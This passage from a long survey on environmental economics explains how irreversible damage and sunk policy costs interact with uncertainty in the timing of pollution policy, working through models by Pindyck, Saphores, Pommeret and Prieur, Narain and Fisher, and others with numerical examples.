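In terms of Epstein's condition, Jₓ still bends downwards at zero, but it now also bends upwards at −k, where restoration becomes worthwhile. Learning restrains a commitment so small that no news would justify restoring any of it, but can increase one so large that the planner would want less of it whatever the news. Mäler and Fisher state this the other way round, with learning raising small initial uses and reducing large ones. Their proof is based on how Jₓ bends as the amount of use changes, whereas Epstein's condition concerns how it bends as beliefs change.

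Mäler and Fisher also argue that the irreversibility effect returns at every level of use if the marginal cost of restoration rises smoothly from zero. This follows from Epstein's condition at least when marginal benefits and marginal restoration costs are linear and new information only shifts marginal benefits up or down.

### When nobody knows whether an act is irreversible

A planner may not know whether she will be able to undo an act. Mäler and Fisher show that, when payoffs separate by period, the best amount of development lies between the amounts for a reversible and an irreversible act, and falls as the probability of irreversibility rises. In the highway example, suppose paving has a 30 per cent chance of being permanent and restoration is otherwise free. With full news about traffic, the expected loss on the last acre is 0.90 instead of 3. The chance of permanence can justify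 caution even if the planner expects to learn nothing about the benefits, since she may already know that she will want less highway later.

Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, found that a chance of being unable to scale an investment down later favours investing less today, while a chance of being unable to scale it up favours investing more. For instance, a town that might never be able to raise its sea wall has a reason to build it higher now. If both adjustments may be impossible, the combined effect can favour investing either more or less.

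Costs that change over time can have a similar effect. Viscusi (1988), in *Irreversible environmental investments with uncertain benefit levels*, gives the example of a fixed cost for enlarging a project later. In such cases the best initial scale may be larger than, smaller than or equal to the scale a planner would choose by considering only the present.

### What a policy argument has to establish

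The irreversibility effect depends on learning rather than on uncertainty itself, so an argument for restraint based on it must show more than that an act is hard to undo and the science is unsettled. Epstein found no general relation between how people respond to a smaller risk and how they respond to learning sooner about a risk of the same size. New information must arrive in time for the later decision, and some possible findings must favour going further while others favour having done less. The information must also arrive whether or not anyone acts today, which may not be true of a technology that people learn about by using it.

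Whether expected learning favours restraint depends on how today's act affects later payoffs. If the act only limits later choices and payoffs are otherwise separable by period, expected learning favours restraint. If the act also changes later costs, damage or wealth, the answer depends on whether the information would be worth more after restraint or after commitment. The same comparison is necessary when restraint also closes options, as when a habitat will disappear unless a government pays to protect it.

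Even when every condition holds, the right amount to commit may be large, as it is in the earlier land example with D₁ = 40. The effect implies only that a planner who expects to learn more should commit no more than she would if she expected to learn less.

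## Sunk policy costs and lasting damage in one model

In pollution policy, today's choice both closes options and changes later payoffs, so each case has to be worked out separately. Pindyck worked through one in the 2001 draft of his paper on timing, which was published in a journal in 2002. His model takes only a few lines of algebra, and small changes in its assumptions can reverse the answer.

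### The pollutant, the damage and the policy

Factories emit E tons of a pollutant a year, and M is the stock of it that has built up in the air or in a lake. Each year a share δ of the stock, the decay rate, disappears naturally. The stock therefore changes at the rate

dM/dt = E − δM.

At a decay rate of 2 per cent a year, half of a ton emitted today will still be in the stock in about 35 years. Each ton in the stock does θ dollars of damage a year. The government can permanently end all emissions by adopting a policy that costs K, none of which it can recover.

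The policy's value can be calculated from the damage done by one ton of emissions. That yearly damage shrinks at the rate δ as the ton decays, and the government discounts future damage at the rate r, so the present value of the ton's total damage is θ/(r + δ). The present value of the damage from emitting E tons a year forever is therefore Eθ/[r(r + δ)].

In Pindyck's base case, E is 300,000 tons, θ is $20, r is 0.04, δ is 0.02 and K is $2 billion. One ton then causes $333 of damage, a year's emissions cause $100 million, and all future emissions cause $2.5 billion. Adopting the policy today has an NPV of $0.5 billion, so under the ordinary rule the government should adopt it. The pollution already in the stock doesn't affect this result, because it will decay at the same rate whatever the government decides.

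Only θ is uncertain. It might fall if farmers develop techniques that reduce the harm, or rise if the population changes. Pindyck assumes that in ten years it will move to $10 or $30, with equal probability, and stay there. The policy will then be worth its cost only if θ is at least r(r + δ)K/E, which is $16. A government that waits will adopt the policy if θ rises to $30 but not if it falls to $10.

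### What a ten-year wait saves and what it costs

The opportunity cost of adopting now is the money that the government could expect to save by waiting. If it adopts now, it pays K for certain. If it waits T = 10 years, it has only a 50 per cent chance of paying K, and each dollar it pays then is worth e^(−rT), or about 67 cents, today. The expected saving is

K(1 − ½e^(−rT)) = $1.330 billion.

The opportunity benefit of adopting now is the damage that the government prevents by acting today and would not prevent by waiting. The next ten years of emissions account for part of it:

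Eθ/[r(r + δ)] × (1 − e^(−rT)) = $0.824 billion.

The rest of the opportunity benefit comes from the case in which θ falls to $10. A government that has waited then lets the factories keep emitting forever, which causes $1.25 billion of damage at that θ. Multiplying this by the one-half probability of the case and discounting it over ten years gives $0.419 billion. This brings the total opportunity benefit to $1.243 billion, so waiting is better by $0.087 billion.

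These figures already include the lasting damage. Ten years of emissions would cost $0.824 billion, but only about a quarter of that falls within the ten years. The rest comes later, from tons still in the air when the government makes its second choice. By then it can no longer prevent them. This later damage is most of what Pindyck means by a sunk benefit.

The comparison can also be made as it was for the widget factory. If θ rises to $30, the policy will prevent $3.75 billion of damage at a cost of $2 billion, a gain of $1.75 billion. Multiplying this gain by the one-half probability that θ rises, then discounting it, gives waiting a value of $0.587 billion today, compared with $0.5 billion for adopting now. Pollution during the delay counts as a cost of waiting, as the lost year of sales did for the firm.

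With the other figures unchanged, the government should adopt the policy at once if it costs less than about $1.87 billion, compared with $2.5 billion under the ordinary NPV rule.

### Changing the decay rate and the uncertainty

Pindyck then varies the assumptions. The amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

| Case | Opportunity cost of adopting now | Opportunity benefit of adopting now | Better choice |
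|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait, by 0.087 |
| Decay rate of 1 per cent | 1.330 | 1.492 | Adopt, by 0.162 |
| θ moves to $0 or $40 | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait, by 0.506 |
| Both changes | 1.330 | 0.989 | Wait, by 0.341 |

Halving the decay rate makes each ton last twice as long. This raises the damage from delay but does not affect the cost of the scrubbers, so adopting now becomes the better choice. Adopting now and waiting are worth the same at a decay rate of about 1.6 per cent. Pindyck notes that his rate of 2 per cent is too low for acid in lakes and too high for greenhouse gases, for which he gives a consensus figure nearer 0.5 per cent. At 0.5 per cent, with everything else as in the base case, adopting now would be worth about $0.33 billion more than waiting.

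Lowering the discount rate from 4 to 3.5 per cent makes adoption better by about $0.17 billion, slightly more than halving the decay rate does. People who seem to disagree about irreversibility may therefore disagree about the discount rate instead.

Widening the range of θ, by contrast, favors waiting. If θ will move to $0 or $40, its average is still $20 and the NPV of adopting now is still $0.5 billion, but the advantage of waiting grows almost sixfold. In the base case, if θ fell after the government adopted the policy, the policy would still prevent damage with a present value of $1.25 billion at that date. If θ instead falls to zero, the policy prevents no damage from then on. With this much uncertainty, waiting is better even at the lower decay rate.

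### The good news principle

Pindyck observes that only the low value of θ affects these results. If θ rises, the government will have the policy in force after year ten whether it adopts now or waits, so emissions after that date are the same under both plans. If θ falls, the plans differ, because a government that adopted early has paid for a policy it does not need. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle" because a fall in θ is good news for society.

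The name plays on the "bad news principle" in Bernanke's 1983 article on investment cycles. According to Bernanke, a firm deciding whether to invest now should consider how bad the bad news might be and ignore how good the good news might be. Maoz (2004) explains why in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*. A firm that invests today and a firm that waits for good news will both collect the profits that follow good news, so those profits cancel out of the comparison. The firm therefore only has to weigh the profit it would give up in the meantime by waiting against what it would save by paying later or never.

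Taken literally, this would mean a government could ignore the worst case when deciding whether to keep polluting. Pindyck accepts that this seems counterintuitive but writes that the bad outcome makes "no difference whatsoever" to the calculation. That is true only because he keeps the average of θ at $20, so raising the high value always lowers the low one.

Suppose instead that the low value stays at $10 while the high value rises from $30 to $60. Each ton emitted during the wait may then do $60 of damage in every later year, and the government cannot remove it. This adds about $0.46 billion to the opportunity benefit, making adopting now better than waiting by about $0.37 billion. The two plans are equal when the high value is about $36. The high value would drop out of the comparison if the pollutant cleared within the ten years, but when the pollutant lasts, the government can ignore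 the high value only if the average already includes it.

### Choosing the date freely

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck 1998; journal version 2000) lets a government adopt the policy on any date, so it need not wait exactly ten years. The pollutant and the policy are the same as before, but θ now changes continually, following a geometric Brownian motion, a process that finance theorists use for share prices. The percentage change in θ over any short period is random and does not depend on earlier changes.

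The government therefore knows the current θ but not its future values, and the range of possible values widens the further ahead it looks. The volatility σ measures how large the yearly percentage changes tend to be. If σ is 20 per cent and θ has no trend, a θ of $20 today has about a two-thirds chance of being between $9 and $31 in ten years. That range is close to the $10 and $30 of the two-period model, but in this model the uncertainty never ends, because the following ten years are just as unpredictable. Pindyck defends this assumption by arguing that there is little evidence that uncertainty about the costs of global warming, acid rain or species extinction is being resolved.

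The best plan is to adopt the policy as soon as θ reaches some threshold θ*. Write b for E/[r(r + δ)], the damage that the policy prevents for each dollar of θ, which is $125 million in the base case. Adopting the policy is then worth bθ − K. Until the government adopts it, the right to do so later is worth Aθ^γ, where A is a constant and, if θ has no trend,

γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²).

The exponent γ is always greater than 1, and it falls towards 1 as volatility rises. Two conditions determine A and θ*. The condition called value matching is

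Aθ*^γ = bθ* − K.

At the threshold, the right to adopt must be worth exactly what the government gains by using it. The condition called smooth pasting is

γAθ*^(γ−1) = b.

At the threshold, a small change in θ must change both values by the same amount, so that their graphs touch without crossing.

Multiplying the smooth-pasting condition by θ* shows that γ times the value of the option equals bθ*. Value matching allows us to replace the value of the option with bθ* − K, which gives γ(bθ* − K) = bθ*. Hence

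θ* = [γ/(γ − 1)] × K/b.

The ratio K/b, $16 in the base case, is the value of θ at which the policy passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Uncertainty multiplies this threshold by the hurdle factor, γ/(γ − 1). At a volatility of 20 per cent, γ and the hurdle factor are both 2, so the government should wait until θ reaches $32. At that level, the policy will prevent $4 billion of damage at a cost of $2 billion.

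The smooth-pasting condition identifies the best threshold. Value matching alone cannot do this because, as Maoz points out, citing earlier work by Dumas, it holds for any threshold the government might pick. If θ starts at $20, adopting at once is worth $0.50 billion. A plan to adopt when θ first reaches $24 is worth $0.69 billion today, compared with $0.78 billion for a threshold of $32 and $0.75 billion for $40. Of these plans, only the $32 one satisfies smooth pasting. A lower threshold risks too many purchases that the government would regret, and a higher one allows too much pollution.

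Under the best plan, the government may never adopt a policy that had an NPV of half a billion dollars at the start. If θ starts at $20 and has no trend, it has only a 62.5 per cent chance of ever reaching the $32 at which the government would adopt the policy.

### How much volatility and discounting matter

The threshold rises steeply with volatility.

| Volatility of θ per year | γ | Hurdle factor | Threshold θ* |
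|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | $16 |
| 20 per cent | 2.00 | 2.00 | $32 |
| 40 per cent | 1.37 | 3.73 | $59.71 |
| 60 per cent | 1.19 | 6.34 | $101.47 |
| 80 per cent | 1.11 | 9.90 | $158.38 |

Near the base case, raising the discount rate by one percentage point increases the threshold about as much as raising volatility by ten points. Pindyck argues that volatility still deserves more attention than it gets. Climate economists mostly use real discount rates between 2 and 5 per cent, whereas plausible volatilities cover a much wider range. Most cost-benefit studies also implicitly treat volatility as zero. This criticism is fair, but it also points to a practical weakness of the model. If the volatility of θ could be either 20 or 40 per cent, the threshold could be either $32 or $60.

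The decay rate affects the threshold only through the ordinary level K/b. It does not appear in γ, so it does not change the hurdle factor. Halving the decay rate to 1 per cent lowers the ordinary level from $16 to $13.33 and the threshold from $32 to $26.67. At a θ of $20 the government should still wait, although the same change was enough to make it act in the two-period model. The results differ largely because a government that can choose when to act has more to gain from delay than one that can only delay by exactly ten years.

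The hurdle factor reflects any trend in θ as well as uncertainty. If the government expects θ to grow by 1 per cent a year, the factor is 1.33 even with no volatility, because the government gains by postponing the expense while the yearly benefits are still growing.

Some of Pindyck's other formulas need correcting. *Solving optimal timing problems in environmental economics* (Balikcioglu, Fackler and Pindyck, 2011) reports that the 2000 and 2002 papers both contain incorrect closed-form solutions, and solves the problems numerically instead. An earlier doctoral thesis, *Essays on Environmental and Computational Economics* (2008), found errors in only some of the problems. The thresholds above hold because damage in this version is proportional to the stock, so the value of the option does not depend on M and the short derivation is enough.

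### Why more uncertainty means more delay

In this model, more uncertainty raises the threshold for adopting the policy, no matter how slowly the pollutant decays. According to Pindyck, this is because a government that adopts the policy pays to lower all future emissions, while one that waits a little longer adds only the emissions from that short period.

In the base case, with θ at $20, a year's delay allows emissions that will do $100 million of damage, but saves about $80 million in interest on the $2 billion that the government would otherwise commit. The net cost of waiting is about $20 million a year, or 1 per cent of that sum. In return, the government keeps the option of never spending the money. Greater volatility makes that option more valuable without raising the expected cost of a year's delay. Once θ reaches $32, the net cost is $80 million a year, and waiting is no longer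 worthwhile.

This argument depends, as Pindyck acknowledges, on the policy being impossible to undo. He thinks environmental policies often are, and gives the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, as an example. He adds that reversing a policy has large political costs. But he concedes that complete irreversibility "may be extreme".

In his two-period model, suppose the government can cancel the policy after ten years and recover a share of K. This is realistic if part of K is a stream of payments that can stop, such as the extra price of low-sulphur coal. Firms that think the policy might be reversed may also delay some of their investments, which makes more of the cost recoverable.

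If the government can recover 90 per cent, it will cancel the policy when θ falls to $10, because recovering $1.8 billion is worth more than preventing $1.25 billion of damage. The opportunity cost of adopting now drops from $1.330 billion to $0.726 billion. The opportunity benefit also drops, from $1.243 billion to $0.824 billion, because emissions will resume under either plan if θ falls. Adopting now is therefore better by $0.098 billion. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* (Abel, Dixit and colleagues, 1996) shows more generally that a firm has more reason to invest if it can disinvest later.

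Widening the range of θ then has no further effect. The table gives the advantage of the better choice in billions of dollars. Pindyck does not report the rows for 50 and 100 per cent, but they follow from his formula.

| Share of K recoverable | θ moves to $10 or $30 | θ moves to $0 or $40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wait, 0.087 | Wait, 0.506 |
| 50 per cent | Wait, 0.087 | Wait, 0.170 |
| 90 per cent | Adopt, 0.098 | Adopt, 0.098 |
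| 100 per cent | Adopt, 0.165 | Adopt, 0.165 |

When the government will cancel after good news, the low value of θ no longer affects the comparison, just as the high value didn't before. The two plans then differ only in ten years of emissions and in the money and interest that the government cannot get back. They are equally good when it can recover about 75 per cent of K. If it can recover more than that, widening the range around an average of $20 cannot make waiting better. The claim that more uncertainty always means more delay is therefore a result about policies that are expensive to reverse, and it need not hold for those that are cheap to cancel.

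### Cutting emissions in steps

The government may also be able to limit its commitment by starting small. Ending all emissions at once is rarely the best policy, because the first tons are usually cheap to cut and the last ones expensive. In another example from his 2001 draft, Pindyck assumes that permanently cutting emissions by x tons a year costs 4,000x + 0.02x² dollars. If the government acts now, it should cut 108,333 tons a year, for an NPV of $0.234 billion. After waiting ten years, it should cut about 4,000 tons a year if θ has fallen to $10 and 212,500 if θ has risen to $30. The NPV of waiting is $0.068 billion higher than that of acting now. If the first ton costs $1,000 instead of $4,000, the NPV of acting now is $0.076 billion higher.

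These comparisons allow the government only one cut. If it can cut some emissions now and more later, it should judge each ton separately. At a θ of $20, permanently cutting one ton a year prevents $8,333 of damage. By the same comparison, the government should make that cut today if it costs less than about $6,200, and otherwise wait to see whether θ rises. With costs starting at $4,000, it should cut about 56,000 tons now and raise the total to 212,500 tons if θ rises. The choice between acting and waiting therefore arises partly from treating the policy as a single purchase.

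Pindyck reached a similar conclusion in a 1998 paper for the case where θ changes continually. Each further ton has its own threshold, its ordinary cost-benefit level multiplied by the usual hurdle factor. The government cuts the cheap tons first and cuts more whenever θ reaches a new high. Pindyck simulated this plan 10,000 times at each of many volatilities between 0 and 15 per cent, with θ growing on average by 1 per cent a year. With no volatility, the government cut emissions at once from 300,000 to about 70,000 tons a year and then gradually to zero. With more volatility, it made a smaller first cut, and average emissions were still higher after twenty years. Cutting in steps makes each commitment smaller, but uncertainty still delays each step because even a small permanent cut commits the government to a whole future path.

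If the government gets only one chance to cut emissions but can choose the amount, uncertainty makes the cut later and deeper. In a related example, a government facing no uncertainty would start cutting once θ passed $12, but would cut very little just above that level. At a volatility of 4.5 per cent, it should wait until θ reaches $17 and then cut about 189,000 of the 300,000 tons. If volatility is above about 6.3 per cent, it should wait until ending all emissions is worthwhile. The same plan can therefore include a long period without action and a drastic policy later.

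### Uncertainty about the pollutant itself

So far the government has known how much pollution there will be and has been unsure only of the harm from each ton. Pindyck also considers the reverse, in which θ is fixed and the stock fluctuates at random. If damage is proportional to the stock, these fluctuations do not affect the decision, because removing a ton is worth the same however large the stock is. He therefore makes damage proportional to the square of the stock, so that each extra ton does more harm than the one before.

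In his example, the policy costs $4 billion and the government should adopt it once the stock reaches a threshold. The threshold is 10.67 million tons with no fluctuations, 13.05 million when the standard deviation of the yearly shocks is 1 million tons, and 25.75 million when it is 4 million, so more uncertainty again means more delay.

Saphores (2002), in *Environmental Uncertainty and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, found a flaw in this result. Pindyck's equation allows the stock to fall below zero, which is physically impossible. When Saphores added a floor at zero, the highest of these thresholds fell from 25.75 to 18.50 million tons. With the floor, uncertainty still delays the policy, but the threshold never exceeds 21.33 million tons, however large the shocks become.

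Saphores then let the stock fluctuate more when it is larger, and showed that Pindyck's basic results do not hold under this change. When volatility is low, increasing it may raise or lower the threshold, depending on the model's other parameters. When volatility is high enough, the government should adopt the policy immediately. Pindyck had suggested in 1998 that his results would hold under such a change, and wrote in 2001 that he had seen little evidence for fluctuations of this kind.

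Damage rises with the square of the stock, so a swing upwards adds more harm than an equal swing downwards removes, and larger swings raise the average damage. If the swings also grow with the stock, continued emissions make future swings larger. At a discount rate of 4 per cent and a decay rate of 2 per cent, the expected damage grows without limit as the yearly volatility of the stock approaches about 28 per cent, while the cost of the policy stays the same. Uncertainty then raises both the expected benefit of acting and the value of waiting, and Saphores concludes that there is "no simple irreversibility effect" when both kinds of irreversibility are present.

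Governments may also be unable to measure the stock accurately. Garcia (2024), in *Optimal Timing of Environmental Policy Under Partial Information*, models a decision maker who sees only a noisy indicator of a declining stock of natural capital, such as forests or fisheries. With perfect measurement, more volatility often raises the threshold for adopting a protective policy, as in Pindyck's work. With noisy measurement, it can lower the threshold, because volatility also makes the estimate of the stock less reliable. The policy in this model freezes the stock at its current level and is worth more when more is left, so the decision maker adopts it when the stock is high. With an accumulating pollutant, however, the reason to act grows as conditions get worse, so Garcia's result may not carry over.

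## What decides which irreversibility weighs more

In Pindyck's model, lasting damage made early action more attractive, while sunk costs and uncertainty favoured delay. Other economists have combined the same two irreversibilities, and some find that uncertainty calls for lower emissions today while others find that it calls for higher ones. Much of the conflict arises because they define "irreversible" differently.

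### Four meanings of "irreversible"

Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, sort the literature by two definitions of irreversible damage and two of irreversible policy. In some models, damage is irreversible because the pollutant never decays, or stops decaying once the stock passes a critical level and nature can no longer absorb it. In others, it is irreversible because emissions cannot fall below zero, so the pollutant may decay naturally but nobody can remove it. A policy may be irreversible because the equipment lasts a long time, or because nobody can recover the money spent on it.

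Something can be irreversible under one definition in a pair and reversible under the other. Smoke clears within a week, although nobody can remove it sooner. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, but machines can take some of it out. A delivery van lasts for ten years, yet its owner can sell it next week, whereas the money spent on a month's advertising cannot be recovered.

For this reason, Narain and Fisher argue in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming* (1999) that the cost of converting equipment to another use matters, not how long the equipment lasts. Pommeret and Prieur raise another doubt about durability, which is that long-lived equipment caps later emissions in a 1996 model by Kolstad, but a real firm with that equipment could still emit more by producing more.

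The decay rate is also hard to reduce to a single number. Narain and Fisher cite an estimate that 13 to 18 per cent of emitted carbon dioxide will remain in the air for several thousand years. This matters more when the discount rate is low. Suppose that 15 per cent of a ton never decays and the rest decays at 0.5 per cent a year. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, the permanent part makes the ton only about 2 per cent more harmful than if all of it decayed at 0.5 per cent a year. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, it makes the ton 7.5 per cent more harmful.

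### Lasting damage without an option value

Pommeret and Prieur object that lasting damage creates no option value in Pindyck's model. The government in his model chooses when to pay for the policy, but until then the factories emit a fixed amount every year. It cannot hold back a ton of emissions this year and allow it later if the harm turns out to be small. The decay rate therefore has no effect on the hurdle factor. A ton emitted during the delay is an irrecoverable loss, but it does not change what the government should do the next year.

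The objection is correct, but lasting damage still matters in Pindyck's model. In his two-period example, halving the decay rate was enough to reverse the decision. Uncertainty cannot count against emitting, however, because the only option in the model is the option not to spend. To change that, the model would need a planner who chooses how much to emit and cannot take the emissions back.

### When the limit on later emissions matters

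In Kolstad's *Fundamental Irreversibilities in Stock Externalities* (1996), a planner chooses emissions and abatement equipment, learns more about the damage, and chooses again. Emissions cannot be negative, and the equipment and the pollutant each decay at a fixed rate. According to Fisher, if the planner learns enough, either irreversibility can change today's emissions, and the two have opposite effects. Which is stronger depends on how fast the pollutant decays compared with the equipment, and on how much damage the planner expects.

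*Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) leaves out the equipment and studies only the limit that emissions cannot fall below zero. It shows that expected learning lowers today's emissions if a planner who expected no news would cut later emissions to zero and want to cut them further.

A small example shows why. Suppose a planner will choose emissions again in ten years, when an extra unit will be worth 10 minus the number of units already emitted in that period. The harm from an extra unit is θ times the stock, and θ will turn out to be 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. She emits until the value of an extra unit equals its harm, or emits nothing if the harm is greater from the first unit. The table shows the expected harm from one more unit left over from today.

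| Units left over from today | Harm from one more, without news | Harm from one more, with news |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 12 | 12.0 | 12.7 |

With 4 units left over, the planner will emit something later whatever the news. She can respond to bad news by emitting less, which makes today's emissions less dangerous, so the prospect of learning is a reason to emit more today. With 12 units left over, she would emit nothing later without news, so bad news cannot make her cut further. Good news would make her emit more, and today's leftover units would do more harm as part of a larger stock. In this case, the prospect of learning is a reason to emit less today.

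Ulph and Ulph's condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example, a planner who expects no new information gives up later emissions only if at least 10 units are left over, but learning favours restraint whenever more than 8 are left over.

In *Learning and Stock Effects in Environmental Regulation* (1996), Kolstad simulated climate policy over many periods with a version of DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the world economy. The sunk equipment had a significant effect on early policy. The fact that emissions cannot fall below zero had no effect, because the best level of later emissions was above zero in every scenario, and the planner could make up for emitting too much at first by abating a little more later. Irreversibility and learning together therefore favoured weaker controls in the early years.

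That result holds only if nobody will ever want emissions below zero. *Optimal Climate Policy with Negative Emissions*, which also modifies DICE, lets the planner remove carbon dioxide from the air and finds that removal is very important to the best plan. With removal, the best plan keeps warming by 2100 within the Paris Agreement's range of 1.5 to 2 degrees and lets emissions fall more gradually. Being able to correct mistakes later reduces the need for quick cuts now. But if a government counts on removal that proves unavailable, the limit that made no difference in Kolstad's simulation could become very costly.

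### When a government can pay to clean up

Pommeret and Prieur's planner makes both kinds of irreversible choice. Each unit she emits brings a fixed benefit, and she cannot undo past emissions by emitting a negative amount. But she can pay once for a policy that immediately cuts the pollution stock, M, to the level she wants. The policy costs K for every unit in the stock when she adopts it, and she cannot recover the money. Damage is θM², where θ follows the same kind of random path as in Pindyck's continuous model.

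Without the clean-up policy, the planner adds to the stock only while θM is below a certain ceiling. Under the ordinary NPV rule, the ceiling is

½(ρ + 2δ − α)B,

where ρ is the discount rate, δ the decay rate, α the yearly growth trend of θ and B the benefit from a unit of emissions. When she takes account of uncertainty and of being unable to undo her emissions, she multiplies this ceiling by β/(β + 1), where β is a positive number that falls as volatility rises. This fraction does for emissions what the hurdle factor does for spending. Pommeret and Prieur use a discount rate of 5 per cent, a decay rate of 0.5 per cent, a trend of 3 per cent, a volatility of 20 per cent and a B of 7.14. With those figures, the formula lowers the ceiling from 0.107 to 0.069, or by about 36 per cent.

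The clean-up policy raises the ceiling again, because the planner no longer has to live with every mistake. If the policy is cheap, she pollutes even more than under the NPV rule. If it is expensive, she pollutes less. The two effects cancel when K is about 10. Pommeret and Prieur's own estimate of K, based on the carbon tax in DICE, is 27.28, so in their calibrated model the irreversibility of pollution is the stronger influence. A planner who ignored both irreversibilities would pollute too much. (The paper's introduction and conclusion credit this result to the irreversibility of the policy, but its results section shows the reverse.)

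This finding applies to emissions, not to the date of the policy. Greater uncertainty lowers the emissions ceiling, but it also delays the clean-up, which in the calibrated model comes only when θM is more than twenty times the ceiling. Which irreversibility weighs more therefore depends on whether the decision is how much to emit or when to spend on the clean-up.

The calibration is also rough. Pommeret and Prieur set the volatility about as high as their model allows, and they expect the result would be weaker if the planner could clean up more than once. In their later version, *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* (2013), the policy speeds up natural decay instead of removing part of the stock.

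### When the policy prevents instead of cures

The cost of the policy has the opposite effect in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, by Saphores and Carr. In their model, a government can pay once to cut emissions of a pollutant whose stock fluctuates at random. If the policy is cheap enough, a little uncertainty makes the government act sooner. As the cost rises, the sunk spending matters more, and a little uncertainty can make the government wait longer.

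The two papers are compatible because one models spending to prevent pollution and the other models spending to undo it. In Saphores and Carr's model, a higher cost means the government wastes more money if the policy proves unnecessary. Pommeret and Prieur's planner has more reason to avoid pollution when the cost is higher, because the pollution is then harder to undo.

Saphores and Carr find that the government should cut emissions immediately when the fluctuations are large enough. As in Saphores's 2002 paper, the fluctuations grow with the stock, so more uncertainty raises the expected benefit of a cut but not its cost.

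Saphores and Carr also solve the problem without any uncertainty, and find that waiting can still be worthwhile if the stock is growing, because the government postpones the expense until the damage is greater. If the stock is shrinking, the benefit of a cut falls every year, so the government should act now or never. With emissions of 300,000 tons a year and a decay rate of 2 per cent, the stock shrinks by itself whenever it is above 15 million tons.

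### Sunk equipment with and without learning

Narain and Fisher conclude in a 1999 paper that the persistence of greenhouse gases affects abatement more than sunk equipment does. Pommeret and Prieur cite a later paper by the same economists for the opposite conclusion. Both accounts are accurate, because the two papers use different models.

In the 1999 model, a person divides a fixed income each period between consumption, which pollutes, and equipment that cuts the pollution. The longer the pollutant lasts, the more she invests in the long run. She invests the same amount whether or not she can turn the equipment back into consumption, because she never receives news that would make her want to. In the simulations, being able to convert the equipment changes her consumption only if she starts with too much equipment, which policymakers rarely do.

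Narain and Fisher (2000), in *The Optimal Control of a Stock Pollutant with Sunk Capital*, extend the argument to other pollutants. For example, a government can pay for an underground store for nuclear waste or leave the slowly decaying waste at the power stations, exposing people nearby to low levels of radiation whose effects are uncertain. The paper also shows that much depends on how "sunk" and "lasting damage" are defined. If "sunk" means durable, sunk equipment can lower long-run investment because it needs replacing less often. If "lasting damage" means only that emissions cannot be negative, that limit has no long-run effect, because a steady stock needs some emissions to offset its decay. A policymaker who used these definitions would invest less than one who used Narain and Fisher's.

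*Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility* (Fisher and Narain, 2003) adds learning to the model. A planner invests in equipment in one period and learns at the start of the next whether warming has caused a harmful change in the climate and, if so, how bad it is. The equipment may then prove useless, so it matters whether she can get her money back. She invests less when more of the equipment's cost is sunk, and more when the greenhouse gas stays in the atmosphere longer. The effect of sunk cost is larger.

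In the working paper behind the article, Fisher and Narain (2002) report that the planner invests about $30 billion in the first period if she can freely turn equipment back into consumption, and nothing if she cannot do so at all. But moving the gas's decay rate from one extreme to the other changes her investment by less than $1.5 billion. They suggest that the decay rate has little effect because each period lasts only ten years, too short for the concentration of greenhouse gases to change much at any decay rate.

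Neither paper can settle which irreversibility weighs more for climate policy. The 1999 model leaves out new information that could make someone regret sunk spending, and the 2003 model leaves out most of the centuries during which greenhouse gas does harm. Fisher notes that early versions of DICE had carbon dioxide returning to its present concentration within a few hundred years. He cites a calculation that the concentration would still be more than twice that level after a thousand years.

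### Catastrophes that emissions make more likely

The effect of a possible catastrophe depends on whether anyone can make it less likely. Fisher's example is the disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which would raise sea levels by five or six metres.

A catastrophe whose probability doesn't depend on emissions can weaken the case for abatement. Narain and Fisher's catastrophe destroys everything of value, and in their equations a yearly chance of p has the same effect as adding p to the discount rate. In Pindyck's base case, one ton causes damage with a present value of $333. A 1 per cent yearly chance of such a catastrophe would lower this to $286, because later damage wouldn't matter if the catastrophe came first.

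If emissions raise the chance of a catastrophe, abatement has the further benefit of lowering that chance. Fisher and Narain find that this increases investment regardless of how much of the equipment's cost is sunk or how long the gas lasts. In Narain and Fisher's theory, however, people may do better to consume today "rather than wait for a tomorrow that may never come" if the risk climbs steeply enough as the pollutant becomes more lasting.

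Suppose that waiting ten years in Pindyck's base case also raised the chance of a catastrophe with a present cost of $50 billion. Without that added risk, waiting is better by only $0.087 billion, so an increase of 0.2 percentage points in the chance of catastrophe would be enough to make adopting the policy now the better choice. A catastrophe of any size would not affect the comparison if it were equally likely under both plans and left the rest of the calculation unchanged.

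### Tipping points and invasive fish

Models also differ in what sets off a catastrophe. In Narain and Fisher's, it can happen in any year, with a probability that depends on the stock, so a high stock remains dangerous while it lasts. In others, it happens when the stock crosses an unknown tipping point, so once the stock has reached a level without harm, only a rise above that level is dangerous. Narain and Fisher chose a yearly risk because the effects of a given stock may appear only after a long lag.

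A hidden tipping point also weakens the usual argument for waiting to learn. If people can learn where it is only by letting the stock rise, they have to take the risk in order to learn, and they find its exact position only by crossing it. The argument would hold again if research could locate the tipping point in advance.

Sims and Finnoff (2014), in *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy*, study the problem using the spread of Asian carp. These fish entered the Mississippi River and moved north, damaging commercial fisheries on the way. A waterway in Illinois connects the river to the Great Lakes, and the usual view is that nobody could eradicate the carp once they were established in the lakes. Measures to stop them have large sunk costs.

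Sims and Finnoff compare the environmental threshold, at which the damage becomes irreversible, with the economic threshold, at which the policy becomes worth its sunk cost. If the economic threshold comes first, the government acts in time. Otherwise, irreversible damage is inevitable because it occurs before acting is worthwhile.

Uncertainty can push the threshold for acting past a tipping point. In Pindyck's example with a fluctuating stock, modest fluctuations raised the threshold for adopting the policy from 10.67 to 13.05 million tons. If there were a tipping point at 12 million tons that the government had not allowed for, it would act in time without the fluctuations but too late with them. A government that knew about the tipping point would have a reason to act earlier, with or without fluctuations.

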